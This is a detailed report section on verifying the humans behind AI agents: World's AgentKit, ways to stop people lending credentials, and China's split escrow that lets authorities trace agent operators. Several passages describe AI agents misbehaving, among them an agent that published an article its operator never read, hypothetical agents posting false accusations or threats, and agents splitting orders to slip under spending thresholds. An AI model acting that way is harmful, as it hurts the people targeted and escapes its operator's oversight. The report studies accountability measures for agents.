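In April 2026, World announced new or expanded integrations with companies including Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Shopify and Okta, which sells software for managing logins. Axios noted at the time that World had struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up. The integrations are weak evidence of AgentKit's popularity, because a company can use World ID to check people without accepting agents, and its customers may not have switched the feature on.

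World later opened AgentKit to more users. Unchained reports that World offered 500 free hats, one per verified human, and that people claimed all of them. If the limit worked, 500 different people got hats. The giveaway does not show how many others wanted to take part, and a free hat is a weak test of whether anyone would rent credentials to get around a limit.

AgentBook could provide better figures, because anyone can count the wallets registered there and the identifiers behind them. The average number of wallets per identifier could then be compared with Moltbook's 88 agents per owner. But registration does not prove use, as the many empty entries in Ethereum's agent registry show. To measure use, services would have to publish how many verified people their agents represented and how often those agents made requests.

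Requiring an iris scan is likely to limit adoption. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* notes that AgentKit does not resolve regulators' concerns about World's collection of biometric data, which have led to suspensions or investigations in countries including Portugal and South Korea. In DL Research's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, Dominik Clemente of the World Foundation describes plans for AgentKit to accept other credentials, such as passports. That would let more people register agents, but someone who enrolled with both a passport and an iris scan might get two identifiers and twice the free uses.

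## Measures against lending a credential, tested on software holders

AgentKit would count an operator who rented 100 World IDs as 100 people, as would any other system that counts credentials. Designers have mostly assumed that few people will lend, because a borrower could harm them or because lending would be a nuisance. Some designs make lending riskier by tying a credential to everything else its holder has, and others make it more awkward by requiring a check of the holder's face when the credential is used. Both measures suit people who present their own credentials, but an operator who sets up an AI agent has to let software act with her authority, which is already a kind of lending.

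### All-or-nothing sharing

Early proposals relied on a secret that mattered outside the system. In *Pseudonym Systems*, Lysyanskaya, Rivest and colleagues had each user register a master key they had reason to keep secret, such as the key to a bank account. Sharing a credential then required sharing that key. The deterrent fails for people with "nothing to lose in the outside world", whom a dishonest registrar could let in.

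Camenisch and Lysyanskaya (2001), in *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation*, noted that such a valuable key does not always exist. They proposed all-or-nothing sharing, which puts the holder's other credentials at risk instead. Suppose Maria has credentials from a library and a clinic, both built on one master secret:

1. When she joins the library, her software encrypts the secrets behind her library credential so that only the master secret can decrypt them.
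2. The software proves to the library that the encrypted copy is genuine, and the library publishes it with the rest of her credential record.
3. The clinic does the same with her clinic credential.
4. A friend who borrows her library credential needs the master secret. He can use it to decrypt the clinic's copy as well and pose as Maria there.

The published copies must not reveal that they belong to the same person, so Camenisch and Lysyanskaya designed encryption that hides which key produced each copy. Joining an organisation takes each side about 200 exponentiations, compared with 22 for showing a credential in their basic system, and the organisation stores about 3 KB per user. Both the computation and the storage are negligible for a modern computer.

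The strength of the deterrent depends on how much the lender has to lose:

lending pays when *r* > *p* × *L*

Here *r* is the rent, *p* is the chance that the borrower abuses the master secret, and *L* is what the lender would then lose. If the rent is $30 and the chance of abuse is 1%, a lender with $5,000 at risk expects to lose $50 and should refuse, but one with $500 at risk expects to lose only $5 and gains by lending. A person who enrolled only to rent out the credential has almost nothing else to lose.

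A master secret can also harm people who never lend their credentials. *A Decentralised Digital Identity Architecture* (2019) rejects the idea partly because someone could force a holder to prove that two credentials share a master secret, which would link them. It recommends single-use credentials that an issuer hands out in small batches.

AI agents make these dangers worse. If Maria gives her agent the master secret so that it can borrow library books, an attacker who hijacks the agent can also get into her clinic account. Copying the agent could be just as harmful. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya describe a single-use credential that reveals the master secret if its holder shows it twice. Two copies of an agent restored from one backup could easily show the same credential to the same shop, which could then use all of Maria's credentials.

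Maria can avoid this by keeping the secret on her phone and signing a limited grant for her agent. All-or-nothing sharing then penalises neither her nor someone who signs the same kind of grant for a stranger's agent, because neither shares a secret. Secure hardware can also let an owner grant limited use of a key without handing it over, which removes the lender's risk.

### Checking the person again

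A second defence is to check that the enrolled person is present when the credential is used. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) points out that tying a credential to a phone is not enough, because the owner can lend the phone to a relative or friend. The paper describes proposals for a hardware token that displays the holder's photograph and for a credential that contains a biometric template. *SoK: Trusting Self-Sovereign Identity* (2024) credits Impagliazzo and More with a scheme that ties anonymous credentials to biometrics while preserving the holder's privacy.

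Haig reports in *Worldcoin Pilots 'Face Auth' Account Verification To Prevent Fraud* that World introduced Face Auth, its selfie check, to curb both sales and thefts of World IDs. It should work fairly well against sales, because a seller who has left with the money is not there to take the next selfie.

*BioBind* describes a stricter check. A service sends a challenge, and a certified device photographs the person, ties the photograph to that challenge and signs the result. The person's phone then proves in zero knowledge that the new face is close enough to the enrolled one. The device's signature addresses a weakness in BAID, the agent-identity system whose face check might accept stored numbers in place of a new photograph. In tests, preparing the proof took a median of about two seconds. World has drafted an alternative in which a secure area on a cloud server compares the faces. The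 user must send the image off the phone and trust the server's provider.

An agent has no face, so all of these checks have to interrupt its operator. Suppose Maria's agent makes 1,000 calls a day, or one every 86 seconds, and each check takes 10 seconds of her time.

| When Maria has to appear | Checks a day | Her time each day | Calls between checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| For every call | 1,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 1 |
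| Every 15 minutes | 96 | 16 minutes | About 10 |
| Every hour | 24 | 4 minutes | About 42 |
| Once a day | 1 | 10 seconds | 1,000 |

Checking every call would make the agent useless, since Maria would have to wake every minute and a half all night. A daily check is easy for her, but it leaves 1,000 calls unsupervised. Someone who stole access to her agent just after the check would have a full day to use it.

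Frequent checks are even less effective when the lender cooperates. If *n* is the number of calls a day, *v* the renter's profit on each, *k* the number of checks and *w* the lender's pay for each check, then

renting pays while *n* × *v* > *k* × *w*

Suppose each call earns the renter half a cent, for a total of $5 a day, and the lender accepts one cent for each 10-second check. That is more than someone earning the median Russian wage in the Idena study would make in the same time. Renting stays profitable until the service demands 500 checks a day, about one every three minutes. At that rate, Maria would spend 83 minutes a day looking at a camera. A real lender would probably want more than a cent per check for such constant interruptions, but Maria would find them just as unpleasant.

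Idena's history supports this reasoning, because paid participants kept returning for its tests. A face check can confirm that the enrolled person is present, but not that the agent works for that person.

### Complete Knowledge

An ordinary proof that Maria's side knows a key does not show that anyone can use the key freely. In *Complete Knowledge*, Kelkar, Babel and colleagues (2023) call a key "encumbered" if its holder can use it only in restricted ways. They designed a proof that somebody has the entire key in readable form and can sign anything with it.

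To make the proof, the holder has to pass information through a particular piece of equipment, and whoever runs the equipment can read what goes in. An honest holder must almost always succeed. In addition, for any practical method of attempting the proof,

Pr(verifier accepts) < Pr(whoever runs the equipment can obtain the key) + a negligible amount

A successful proof therefore means, almost certainly, that someone could have copied the key.

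Kelkar and colleagues built this in two ways, the simpler of which uses secure hardware. The holder enters the key in plain form into a known program, and the hardware signs a statement that the program received it. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody can run one secure area inside another. Researchers have found serious flaws in Intel's SGX, the hardware Kelkar and colleagues use as their main example.

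The other version uses a Bitcoin-mining chip, which accepts only unencrypted data and does its calculations about a million times faster than an ordinary processor. The verifier sets puzzles with a time limit that only such a chip can reliably meet. Each attempt at a puzzle must contain an answer of this form:

answer = random number + challenge × key

One answer reveals nothing about the key, but two answers with the same random number and different challenges reveal it, as with the straight line in rate-limiting nullifiers. Solving a puzzle nearly always takes many attempts with different challenges, so whoever runs the chip sees enough answers to calculate the key. The verifier receives only one answer for each puzzle.

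The researchers tested this with an obsolete mining machine that cost about $100. The proof took 12 rounds of 12 seconds, and the holder had to solve more than half of the puzzles. With their settings, the machine should solve about 89% of them, while a network of 10,000 ordinary processors should solve about 11%. The machine would therefore pass the test more than 99.9% of the time, and the network less than once in 10,000 attempts.

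Checking the proof on Ethereum used about 7.6 million units of gas, the measure that determines transaction fees. This would cost about $118 at the October 2023 price that Kelkar and colleagues give. They also wrote an Android app that uses the phone's secure hardware, so people would not need a mining machine. Because this approach is less secure, they recommend it mainly as an extra layer of security or where a failure would do little damage.

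*On the Pitfalls of Modeling Individual Knowledge* (Ciszewski, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a practical attack on the mining version and proposes a repair. The attack works because real hash functions do not behave as the security proof assumed. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) forces the holder to do the calculations one after another. This requires far fewer calculations and could allow people to use standard computers.

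Even a flawless proof would not prevent lending. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that it shows only that "some entity" has complete knowledge of the key, so a renter who is given the key can produce the proof. The proof does make lending riskier, because the lender can no longer keep the key from whoever runs the equipment that produces it. If the lender produces the proof herself, the renter has to accept that she might use the key too. If the renter's equipment produces it, all-or-nothing sharing would expose all the lender's other credentials.

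Kelkar and colleagues treat the proof as permanently valid, since nobody can undo the exposure of a key. But a proof that Maria made at enrolment would not show who is using her credential a year later. Her agent could not produce a new proof for every call. At 144 seconds each, 1,000 proofs a day would take 40 hours of mining, and checking them on Ethereum would cost about $118,000. A website could avoid that fee by checking the proofs on its own server, but the mining would take just as long.

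Complete Knowledge also conflicts with good security for agents. A careful operator keeps her key where the agent can request signatures but cannot read the key, so a hijacked agent cannot leak it. If a website required the agent itself to prove complete knowledge, Maria would have to expose her whole key to the machine that runs the agent.

Kelkar and colleagues describe a related proof called "key-coupling", which shows that one party knows two keys in full. A website could use it to check that whoever holds a personhood credential also holds the agent's key. This would make renting harder, because a lender and a stranger could pass only if one of them trusted the other with a key. But the same would be true of Maria and a company that kept its own keys, if she hired an agent from it.

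### Telling delegation from rental

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, distinguish letting an agent use an account from transferring the account to someone else. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have software exercise privileges she already has. She must be able to withdraw that authority, and the agent must act as her representative and cannot do more than she could.

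Zhang and Xu compare three ways of assigning control over agents' access to platforms. If platforms can refuse all agents, they can protect their systems, but they can also shut out useful agents after users and developers have invested in them. If users have an unconditional right to delegate, agent companies have too little reason to prevent harm to other people. Zhang and Xu favour "certified delegation", under which a platform must accept agents that meet requirements such as clear authorisation, records for auditing and compliance with rate limits. In their simulations, this loses less value than either extreme, but they chose the parameters for illustration rather than estimating them from a real platform.

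Certification could make agents safer without revealing who benefits from them. Suppose Maria authorises an agent to buy her two concert tickets, and Tom, for a fee, authorises a reseller's agent to buy two for the reseller. Both grants carry a valid signature and allow two tickets, and Maria and Tom can each cancel theirs. The reseller's agent might keep excellent records. By Zhang and Xu's definition, Tom's grant is not true delegation because the agent does not represent him, but the ticket seller cannot tell this from the credential.

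The seller could refuse all agents, which would stop both Tom's arrangement and Maria's. It could also print a name on each ticket and check it at the door. That would stop the reseller but give up Maria's anonymity, and it would not work for a service such as a search engine, where nobody turns up in person.

### Shorter grants, fewer checks and deposits

Since a service cannot reliably separate the two cases, it can try to limit the damage from either, for example by making each grant brief. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, every delegation has a start and an end time, and the owner can revoke it early. If Maria's grants lasted an hour and allowed 42 calls each, someone who stole one could make at most 42 calls instead of 1,000. As South pointed out, the time limit alone would do little to restrain fast software.

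Short grants work against theft but do little about willing lenders. Maria's phone has to renew the grant 24 times a day. If it does so automatically, Tom's phone can do the same for the reseller. If she has to approve each renewal with a face scan, she is back to an hourly check. The evidence for short grants consists of designs and security arguments, and none of these sources measures how short grants affect lending.

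Another compromise is to check the person only before important actions. ForkLog reports that developers using World's integration with Vercel, a company that hosts websites and AI applications, can require human verification at any step of an agent's work. Suppose five of Maria's 1,000 daily calls involve publishing something or spending more than €20. The checks would take her 50 seconds a day, and the other 995 calls would go ahead without her.

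The service has to define weighty actions carefully. An agent could avoid a €20 threshold by placing three orders of €15, so the service should also keep a running total. The approval screen also has to show the action, not just unlock a session. MJ Rathbun's operator said he had not read the article about Shambaugh before the agent published it. On a site with such a check, he would have had to approve the article first, though he could still have done so without reading it. ForkLog's report shows the feature is available but not whether it reduces harm.

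A service could also demand a deposit that the operator forfeits if the agent causes harm. Misuse stops paying when

*q* × *D* > *g*

where *D* is the deposit, *q* is the chance that the service detects and proves the misuse, and *g* is the gain. An agent whose 1,000 daily calls each earn half a cent makes $150 in a 30-day month. If the service catches half of all offenders within that month, the deposit has to exceed $300. If it catches one in ten, the deposit has to exceed $1,500, which many honest people could not afford.

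Privacy makes deposits more expensive. If Maria uses ten services that cannot link her visits, she may need ten deposits of $300. A single deposit would be cheaper, but a service would need a way to claim it without revealing to the others whose it was. Maria could also lose the money if someone hijacked her agent, so she would need a fair way to appeal.

There is little evidence on whether deposits discourage lending. Kelkar and colleagues say in a footnote that deposits discourage people from sharing keys in MACI, a voting system designed to resist bribery, but they give no data. Idena, which locked users' earnings as a stake, offers a closer comparison, and operators still gained control of many accounts there. But the stake was mainly a penalty for selling an account or failing Idena's test, so it does not show how people would respond to losing money over an agent's behaviour.

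Unlike the other measures, a deposit does not depend on knowing whether an agent works for the person who authorised it. Tom would probably ask the reseller to provide the $300. The reseller would then need $30,000 in deposits to rent 100 credentials, and would lose $300 each time the service proved that one of the agents had broken its rules.

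## China's national identity layer for AI agents

A deposit can compensate a victim while the operator stays anonymous, but the harm may exceed the deposit, and a court cannot question or punish an operator it cannot identify. China has built a system in which the state records the operator's identity and businesses never see it. Yifan He, Zhiguang Shan, Le Luo and Wei Wang described it in July 2026 in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. They write that a business can check that a verified person or company is behind an agent, but that only a legal authority can learn which one, by compelling two government agencies in turn.

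Outsiders cannot inspect or reproduce the system, so the main evidence for how it works is a paper by its builders. All four authors have an interest in the system. Yifan He is the founder and chief executive of Red Date Technology, which helped build the platform and owns part of the joint venture that runs it. The other three work for state bodies that take part. Their admissions of weakness are more credible than their other claims because they go against the authors' interests.

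### Dividing an identity between two agencies

In identity escrow, a third party holds someone's identity and reveals it only under set conditions. The Chinese system divides this job between two bodies, an arrangement the paper calls split-knowledge binding. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, knows who the operator is, while the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency, knows which agents the operator has.

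Suppose Maria lived in China and wanted to register her book-buying agent:

1. SIC's app sends her to the ministry's identity app, which verifies her identity and checks her face.
2. The ministry sends SIC a confirmation and a reference number, such as 8814, but not her name. SIC would get 8814 again if she came back, while any other organisation would get a different number for her.
3. SIC gives Maria a digital identifier, such as D52, and files it with 8814.
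4. Maria installs SIC's connector, a program that links agents to the system, on her own computer. SIC registers the agent's public key and issues a signed credential that connects the key to D52. The private key stays with the agent.
5. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which manages the .cn domain, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.

The ministry verifies Maria only once. To add another agent, she registers another key.

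| Who | What they hold |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | 8814 belongs to Maria |
| SIC | 8814 goes with D52, the agent's public key and its address |
| CNNIC | The agent's address, public key and current location online |
| A bookshop | The agent's address and a record of each order |

When the agent places an order, the connector uses the credential to produce a fresh proof that the agent has a verified operator. The bookshop checks and keeps the proof, but does not see 8814, D52 or Maria's name. Each service decides whether to require a proof, and according to the paper, no law yet requires operators to register. Operators will find it harder to avoid registering as more services require proofs.

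Splitting the records protects Maria if only one agency has a leak. The ministry's records contain names and reference numbers but no agents, and SIC's contain agents and reference numbers but no names. Someone who stole both sets could match them by reference number, because the design relies on keeping the records apart and doesn't also use cryptography to prevent matching.

The ministry's half of the system already existed. The Ministry of Public Security's rules, *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), took effect on 15 July 2025. They let people obtain a "network number" that contains no readable identity information and use it to prove who they are online. According to Yangcheng Evening News's *什么是网号、网证？* (2026), a platform may not also ask these users for readable identity details unless the law requires it or the user agrees. If the platform does not need to keep such details, the ministry's service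 should send it only the result of the check.

SIC uses this service in the same anonymous mode. The ministry can also return names to government agencies that have special authorisation, and the paper describes the anonymous mode as the builders' choice. Maria therefore stays anonymous to SIC only as long as SIC keeps using that mode.

### How a trace works

Suppose Maria's agent posts a false accusation against a bookseller on a website that requires a proof for each post.

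1. The bookseller goes to the authorities, because he has no way to discover Maria's name himself.
2. The website hands over its record of the post, which contains the agent's address.
3. The legal authority compels SIC to look up the address and surrender 8814.
4. It then compels the ministry to say who 8814 is.

The authority now knows that the agent belongs to Maria, but SIC still doesn't know her name, and the ministry doesn't know which agent the case concerns.

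The trace depends on the website's record connecting the post to the agent. The system's builders chose to require a proof for each call rather than one at the start of each session. Whether agents also sign individual messages has not been confirmed. More frequent proofs make it easier to show which agent did what, but they also let a service track the agent more closely. If an agent causes harm somewhere that demands no proof, investigators must rely on ordinary evidence.

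A record also cannot show who controlled the agent. The paper assumes that nobody has compromised the operator's device. If an attacker hijacked Maria's agent, the website would have a valid proof and the trace would lead to her, so she would have to convince the court that someone else was responsible.

If GitHub had required such proofs, a court with power over both agencies could have traced MJ Rathbun to its operator. A foreign court would have had more difficulty because countries have no agreement to recognise each other's agent identities. The paper argues that a country whose courts restrain the state should refuse tracing requests from one whose courts do not, unless the requests meet the refusing country's own legal standards. It predicts that the market for agents will split between these two kinds of country, though future treaties could prevent this.

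### Whether redress requires a name

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* compares four ways to hold an AI agent accountable. Monitoring shows what the agent did, a public reputation warns other people about it, and technical restrictions prevent some of the harm. Attribution traces the harmful act to a specific legal person, whether an individual or a company. The paper argues that only attribution gives a victim legal redress, because someone could "watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no defendant".

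The paper's argument is convincing when a victim wants the operator to pay damages, obey a court order or face prosecution, but less so for compensation in general. If the law allowed such claims, the bookseller could get compensation from an insurer, a deposit or the website without anyone naming Maria. The paper's conclusion also follows partly from its definition of accountability as a path to a legal person, which rules out these alternatives.

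Many harms are also too small to justify a trace. A victim has a financial reason to pursue the operator when

*p* × *D* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the trace ends with someone who can pay, *D* is the damages and *c* is the cost of the case. Suppose a case costs €3,000 and the chance of finding someone who can pay is 50%. A bookseller who could win €20,000 for defamation expects to recover €10,000, so suing is worthwhile. But if an agent cheats 1,000 people out of €18 each, none of them will spend €3,000 to recover €18. Unless the police or a consumer group takes up all the complaints together, the operator keeps the €18,000.

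Exclusion works better against the second operator. Banning the person after ten complaints, if a shop could do it, would prevent 99% of the losses, but a ban would not help the defamed bookseller, whose reputation has already suffered.

The Chinese system makes it possible to trace agents to their owners, but it prevents businesses from excluding a person. If a shop blocks the address of Maria's agent, she can register another key and return with a new address. SIC knows that both agents are hers, but the shop cannot tell. The shop also can't enforce a limit of two tickets per person, because 50 agents belonging to one person look the same as 50 customers. A nullifier for each shop would let shops enforce bans and limits without learning customers' names, though the paper does not propose one.

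SIC itself can exclude Maria almost everywhere. If it revoked the credentials filed under 8814, all her agents would fail at their next call to a service that requires a proof. SIC would not need to know her name. The rules allow it to revoke credentials only after a formal request from an authorised government agency, but no technical control prevents it from acting alone.

The paper calls this power a "pseudonymous kill switch" and acknowledges that much about it is undecided, including which agencies may request a block, whether a block affects existing credentials or only new ones, and how a blocked person could appeal. A shop with a complaint about one order can therefore either impose a ban that Maria can evade in minutes or ask the government for a block that could shut down her medical agent as well as her book-buying one.

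### What businesses can still learn

An agent's public address is the same at every service, so services can combine their records of it. Suppose Maria's agent orders books about diabetes from one shop, test strips from another and a taxi to a clinic. If the three companies shared their records, they would have a detailed profile of the agent's owner, and they might identify her from the taxi's pick-up point. The paper concedes that no identity system can stop an agent from revealing its owner through what it does.

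Maria can limit the damage by using a separate agent for each purpose. The agents' addresses have nothing visible in common because the proofs do not include D52. This protects her better than AgentKit, whose public registry appears to list all of a person's agents under one identifier. However, SIC can still see all of her agents together. A new reference number for each agent would prevent this, but it would make it harder for SIC to revoke all of a person's agents or to trace a person who used several.

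Sub-agents weaken this protection. A sub-agent that runs through the same connector as its parent also uses the parent's key, so a service can link everything they do but cannot tell them apart. If Maria's agent starts ten sub-agents and one sends threats, the records show only that one of the eleven did it. A trace would still lead to Maria, which may be enough for the victim, but it would not help Maria find out which program had failed.

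If a hired sub-agent were run by another company, that company would normally have its own connector and registration. A trace could then identify the company, but it would not determine how to divide the blame.

### Companies as operators

A company registers through the China Organization Data Service, which manages business registration data for the country's market regulator, instead of going through the police ministry's identity check. The paper says little more about companies because their identities are mostly public and privacy matters more for individuals.

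If the company itself is registered, no employee has to vouch for its agents with a personal credential. The agents stay linked to the company when staff leave, and a victim can sue the company, which probably has more money than the employee.

But someone trying to avoid responsibility could register agents under a company with no assets and close it after the first complaint, as the owners of phoenix companies do. The trace would correctly identify the company, but the victim would have nobody worth suing unless the law allowed a claim against its owners. Investigators could at least start from a name on the business register.

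### Straw operators

The ministry's face check can confirm that a real person is registering, but not that the agents will work for that person. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* expects a black market in verified identities, like those that other real-name systems have produced. A trace would then end with the person paid to register, who may have no money and may not know who paid them. The paper accepts that the police would have to find the real operator by other means, such as following the payments.

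China's system makes it cheap to pass for many people by using a straw operator. An operator needs 100 World IDs to pass for 100 people on a service that uses AgentKit. In the Chinese system, one straw operator can register 100 agents after a single face check, and businesses see 100 unrelated addresses. If each straw operator charged $30, passing for 100 people would cost $3,000 with AgentKit and $30 in the Chinese system.

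A straw operator in China takes a greater risk than someone who lends a World ID, because the operator could face a lawsuit or a police investigation, while the lender might lose access to some services. If the chance of being traced is 5% and the likely penalty is $2,000, the expected loss is $100, and a well-informed person should refuse an offer of $30. Not everyone would be well informed, as Idena's pools showed.

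Requiring a new face check for each agent would make this harder but would be tedious for operators who run many agents. It also would not stop a willing straw operator from completing every check.

### One state holds both halves

The split does not protect anyone from a government that can give orders to both agencies. The paper states that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both and that nothing in the technology would block an improper request. With enough orders, or a law that allowed requests in bulk, the authorities could identify every operator in the system.

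Two separate orders leave more evidence than one search of a single database. SIC may record which agent an authority asked about and when, and the ministry may record which reference number it looked up. The traces are still difficult to audit, because nobody outside the tracing authority can combine these records to see whom it identified. Doing so would bring together the information that the system separates to protect operators' privacy.

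A partial check would still be possible. Suppose SIC reported that it had surrendered 120 reference numbers in a year, and the ministry reported 150 lookups of SIC's numbers. An auditor could ask about the other 30 without learning any names. But the auditor could not tell from the totals whether the 120 matching traces were justified. The paper recommends adding public statistics, regular reviews of who may order a trace, and an independent body with the power to compare both logs.

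Maria would not learn from the system that the authorities had traced her. Neither agency learns that anyone has connected her to an agent, so only the authority that ordered the trace could tell her. If it did not, she could not challenge the trace. Over time, the government could extend tracing from serious crimes to minor offences or criticism of officials without changing any software.

Security researchers have long opposed systems that give governments special access to private data. The paper responds to reports by Harold Abelson and others from 1997 and 2015, which warned that such systems create an attractive target for thieves, add dangerous complexity and set a precedent for further access. Splitting the records addresses the first warning well, because a thief who breaks into one agency gets only half of what they need. The paper claims only a partial answer to the second warning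 and no answer to the third.

The paper also sums up the case against its own design, as "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". It replies that registration is voluntary, that businesses cannot see operators' names, and that the design is defensible only where courts or other institutions credibly restrain the authority that orders traces. The paper declines to say whether China meets this condition, which its authors consider a legal question outside their expertise. But its own test rules out escrow unless someone can show that such restraint exists, and it offers no evidence of this. The paper therefore shows that China could build the system but leaves open whether China should use it.

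### Escrow, shared keys and the European wallet

A trace could instead require several parties to combine pieces of a cryptographic key, as when several openers share the key that reveals who made a group signature. Suppose five courts each held a piece and any three could reveal an operator's name. Two corrupt courts could not reveal it, whatever orders they received, because two pieces would not be enough to recover the name. In 2006, Stefan Köpsell, Rolf Wendolsky and Hannes Federrath proposed a system of this type in which only the police learn the user's identity.

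The paper concedes that this approach, which it calls cryptographic threshold, resists abuse better than China's. But the courts would have to replace lost or outdated pieces of the key, and if three of the five lost theirs, nobody could carry out a lawful trace. A government that appointed all five courts might still pressure three of them. The builders did not adopt the approach because they would have had to change the ministry's national identity service, which the agent project did not control.

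The EU Digital Identity Wallet, due in every member state by December 2026, stores official credentials on a person's phone and lets the person choose what to reveal each time. The law behind it covers people and businesses, and the paper notes that the wallet has no feature for connecting an agent to its operator.

Maria could still use a wallet to prove something about herself before she authorised an agent, but this would do little to help anyone the agent harmed. She could refuse to reveal her name, and the wallet has no built-in way for a court to obtain it. It would also be impractical for her to approve each disclosure if the agent made 1,000 calls a day. The wallet's pseudonyms would not make bans effective either, because users can replace them.

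The paper also questions the wallet's privacy. EU law forbids issuers to collect data that would let them track users without permission. However, the wallet's current credential formats reveal the issuer's signature, which is identical every time Maria presents the same credential. If a bookshop sent a copy to the issuer, the issuer could recognise its signature and learn that she had been there. Giving her single-use credentials would stop two shops from matching her visits, but the issuer could still recognise each credential. An anonymous credential would avoid this problem. The criticism comes from people who run a rival system, but it follows from how ordinary signatures work.

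| | China's state escrow | Cryptographic threshold | EU wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reveal the operator | A legal authority that compels both agencies | Enough key holders acting together | The user |
| What prevents misuse | Law and paperwork | Missing pieces of the key, until enough holders cooperate | The user's consent, and a legal ban on tracking by issuers |
| What happens if the operator refuses to cooperate | The trace still works | The trace works if enough holders take part | The wallet offers no way to trace the operator |

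The paper suggests using state escrow when operators have most reason to fear platforms and advertisers, because it keeps names away from them, and letting people hold their own credentials when the state is the greater danger. This rule is less helpful when an operator has reason to fear both. A journalist in China might want to hide her name from both the platforms she investigates and the police, and state escrow would protect her only from the platforms.

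### No sign of the launch, and several similar systems

The operators planned to open the system to the public in the third quarter of 2026. By early December, they did not appear to have announced a launch or published figures for registered agents or traces. The system may be late, or it may have started quietly with few users.

The authors have promised to report how many people and agents use the system, what misuse occurs and how often the authorities order a trace. Some figures may come as ranges, such as "more than 100,000 agents", and government rules may keep others secret. They also committed in advance not to treat a low number of traces as proof of success, since it might equally mean that the system deters abuse or that hardly anyone uses it.

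Several other Chinese identity systems for agents started in the same months. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, runs a network that registers agents and verifies their identities. According to Xiamen Daily's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026), the network began a trial in Xiamen on 18 September, after an earlier trial in Beijing. In October, Securities Times's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* reported that developers and companies could apply to join.

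CNNIC also takes part in a second system, which is easy to confuse with the first. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) describes a platform that CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud introduced in October. The platform identifies agents through internet domain names and certificates and keeps a tamper-evident log of registrations. The article mentions neither SIC nor the police ministry. On 4 November, organisers of a forum in Wuzhen announced another agent identity platform. Science and Technology Daily's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026) does not name its operator, so it is unclear whether that platform is connected to SIC.

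China also has a separate set of new technical standards for agents, numbered GB/Z 185-2026. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the market regulator released the set on 26 June 2026. Its seven documents cover how agents should identify themselves, find one another and work together. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), a registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it and gives it a unique identity code. The provider can later suspend or revoke the registration.

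In July, officials issued the first codes, just over 2,000, to agents in important industries, according to CCTV News's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). The codes do not show that anyone has used SIC's system. Each code is assigned to an agent, so the number of companies involved could be anywhere from a few dozen to 2,000. In its explanation, the industry ministry does not mention hiding an operator's name from businesses, which is the main purpose of split-knowledge binding.

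The standards are only guidance for now. *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that officials intend to make the identity codes compulsory after trials, and that every agent operating in China may then need one. People's Posts and Telecommunications News's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) reported in July that China is preparing a separate compulsory standard on the security of agents that serve the public.

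A compulsory code would not by itself force operators to register with SIC, but it could in practice if the companies that issue codes accepted only operators already registered with SIC. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* defends the system partly on the grounds that registration is voluntary, and says that its assessment would have to start again if the law made registration compulsory.
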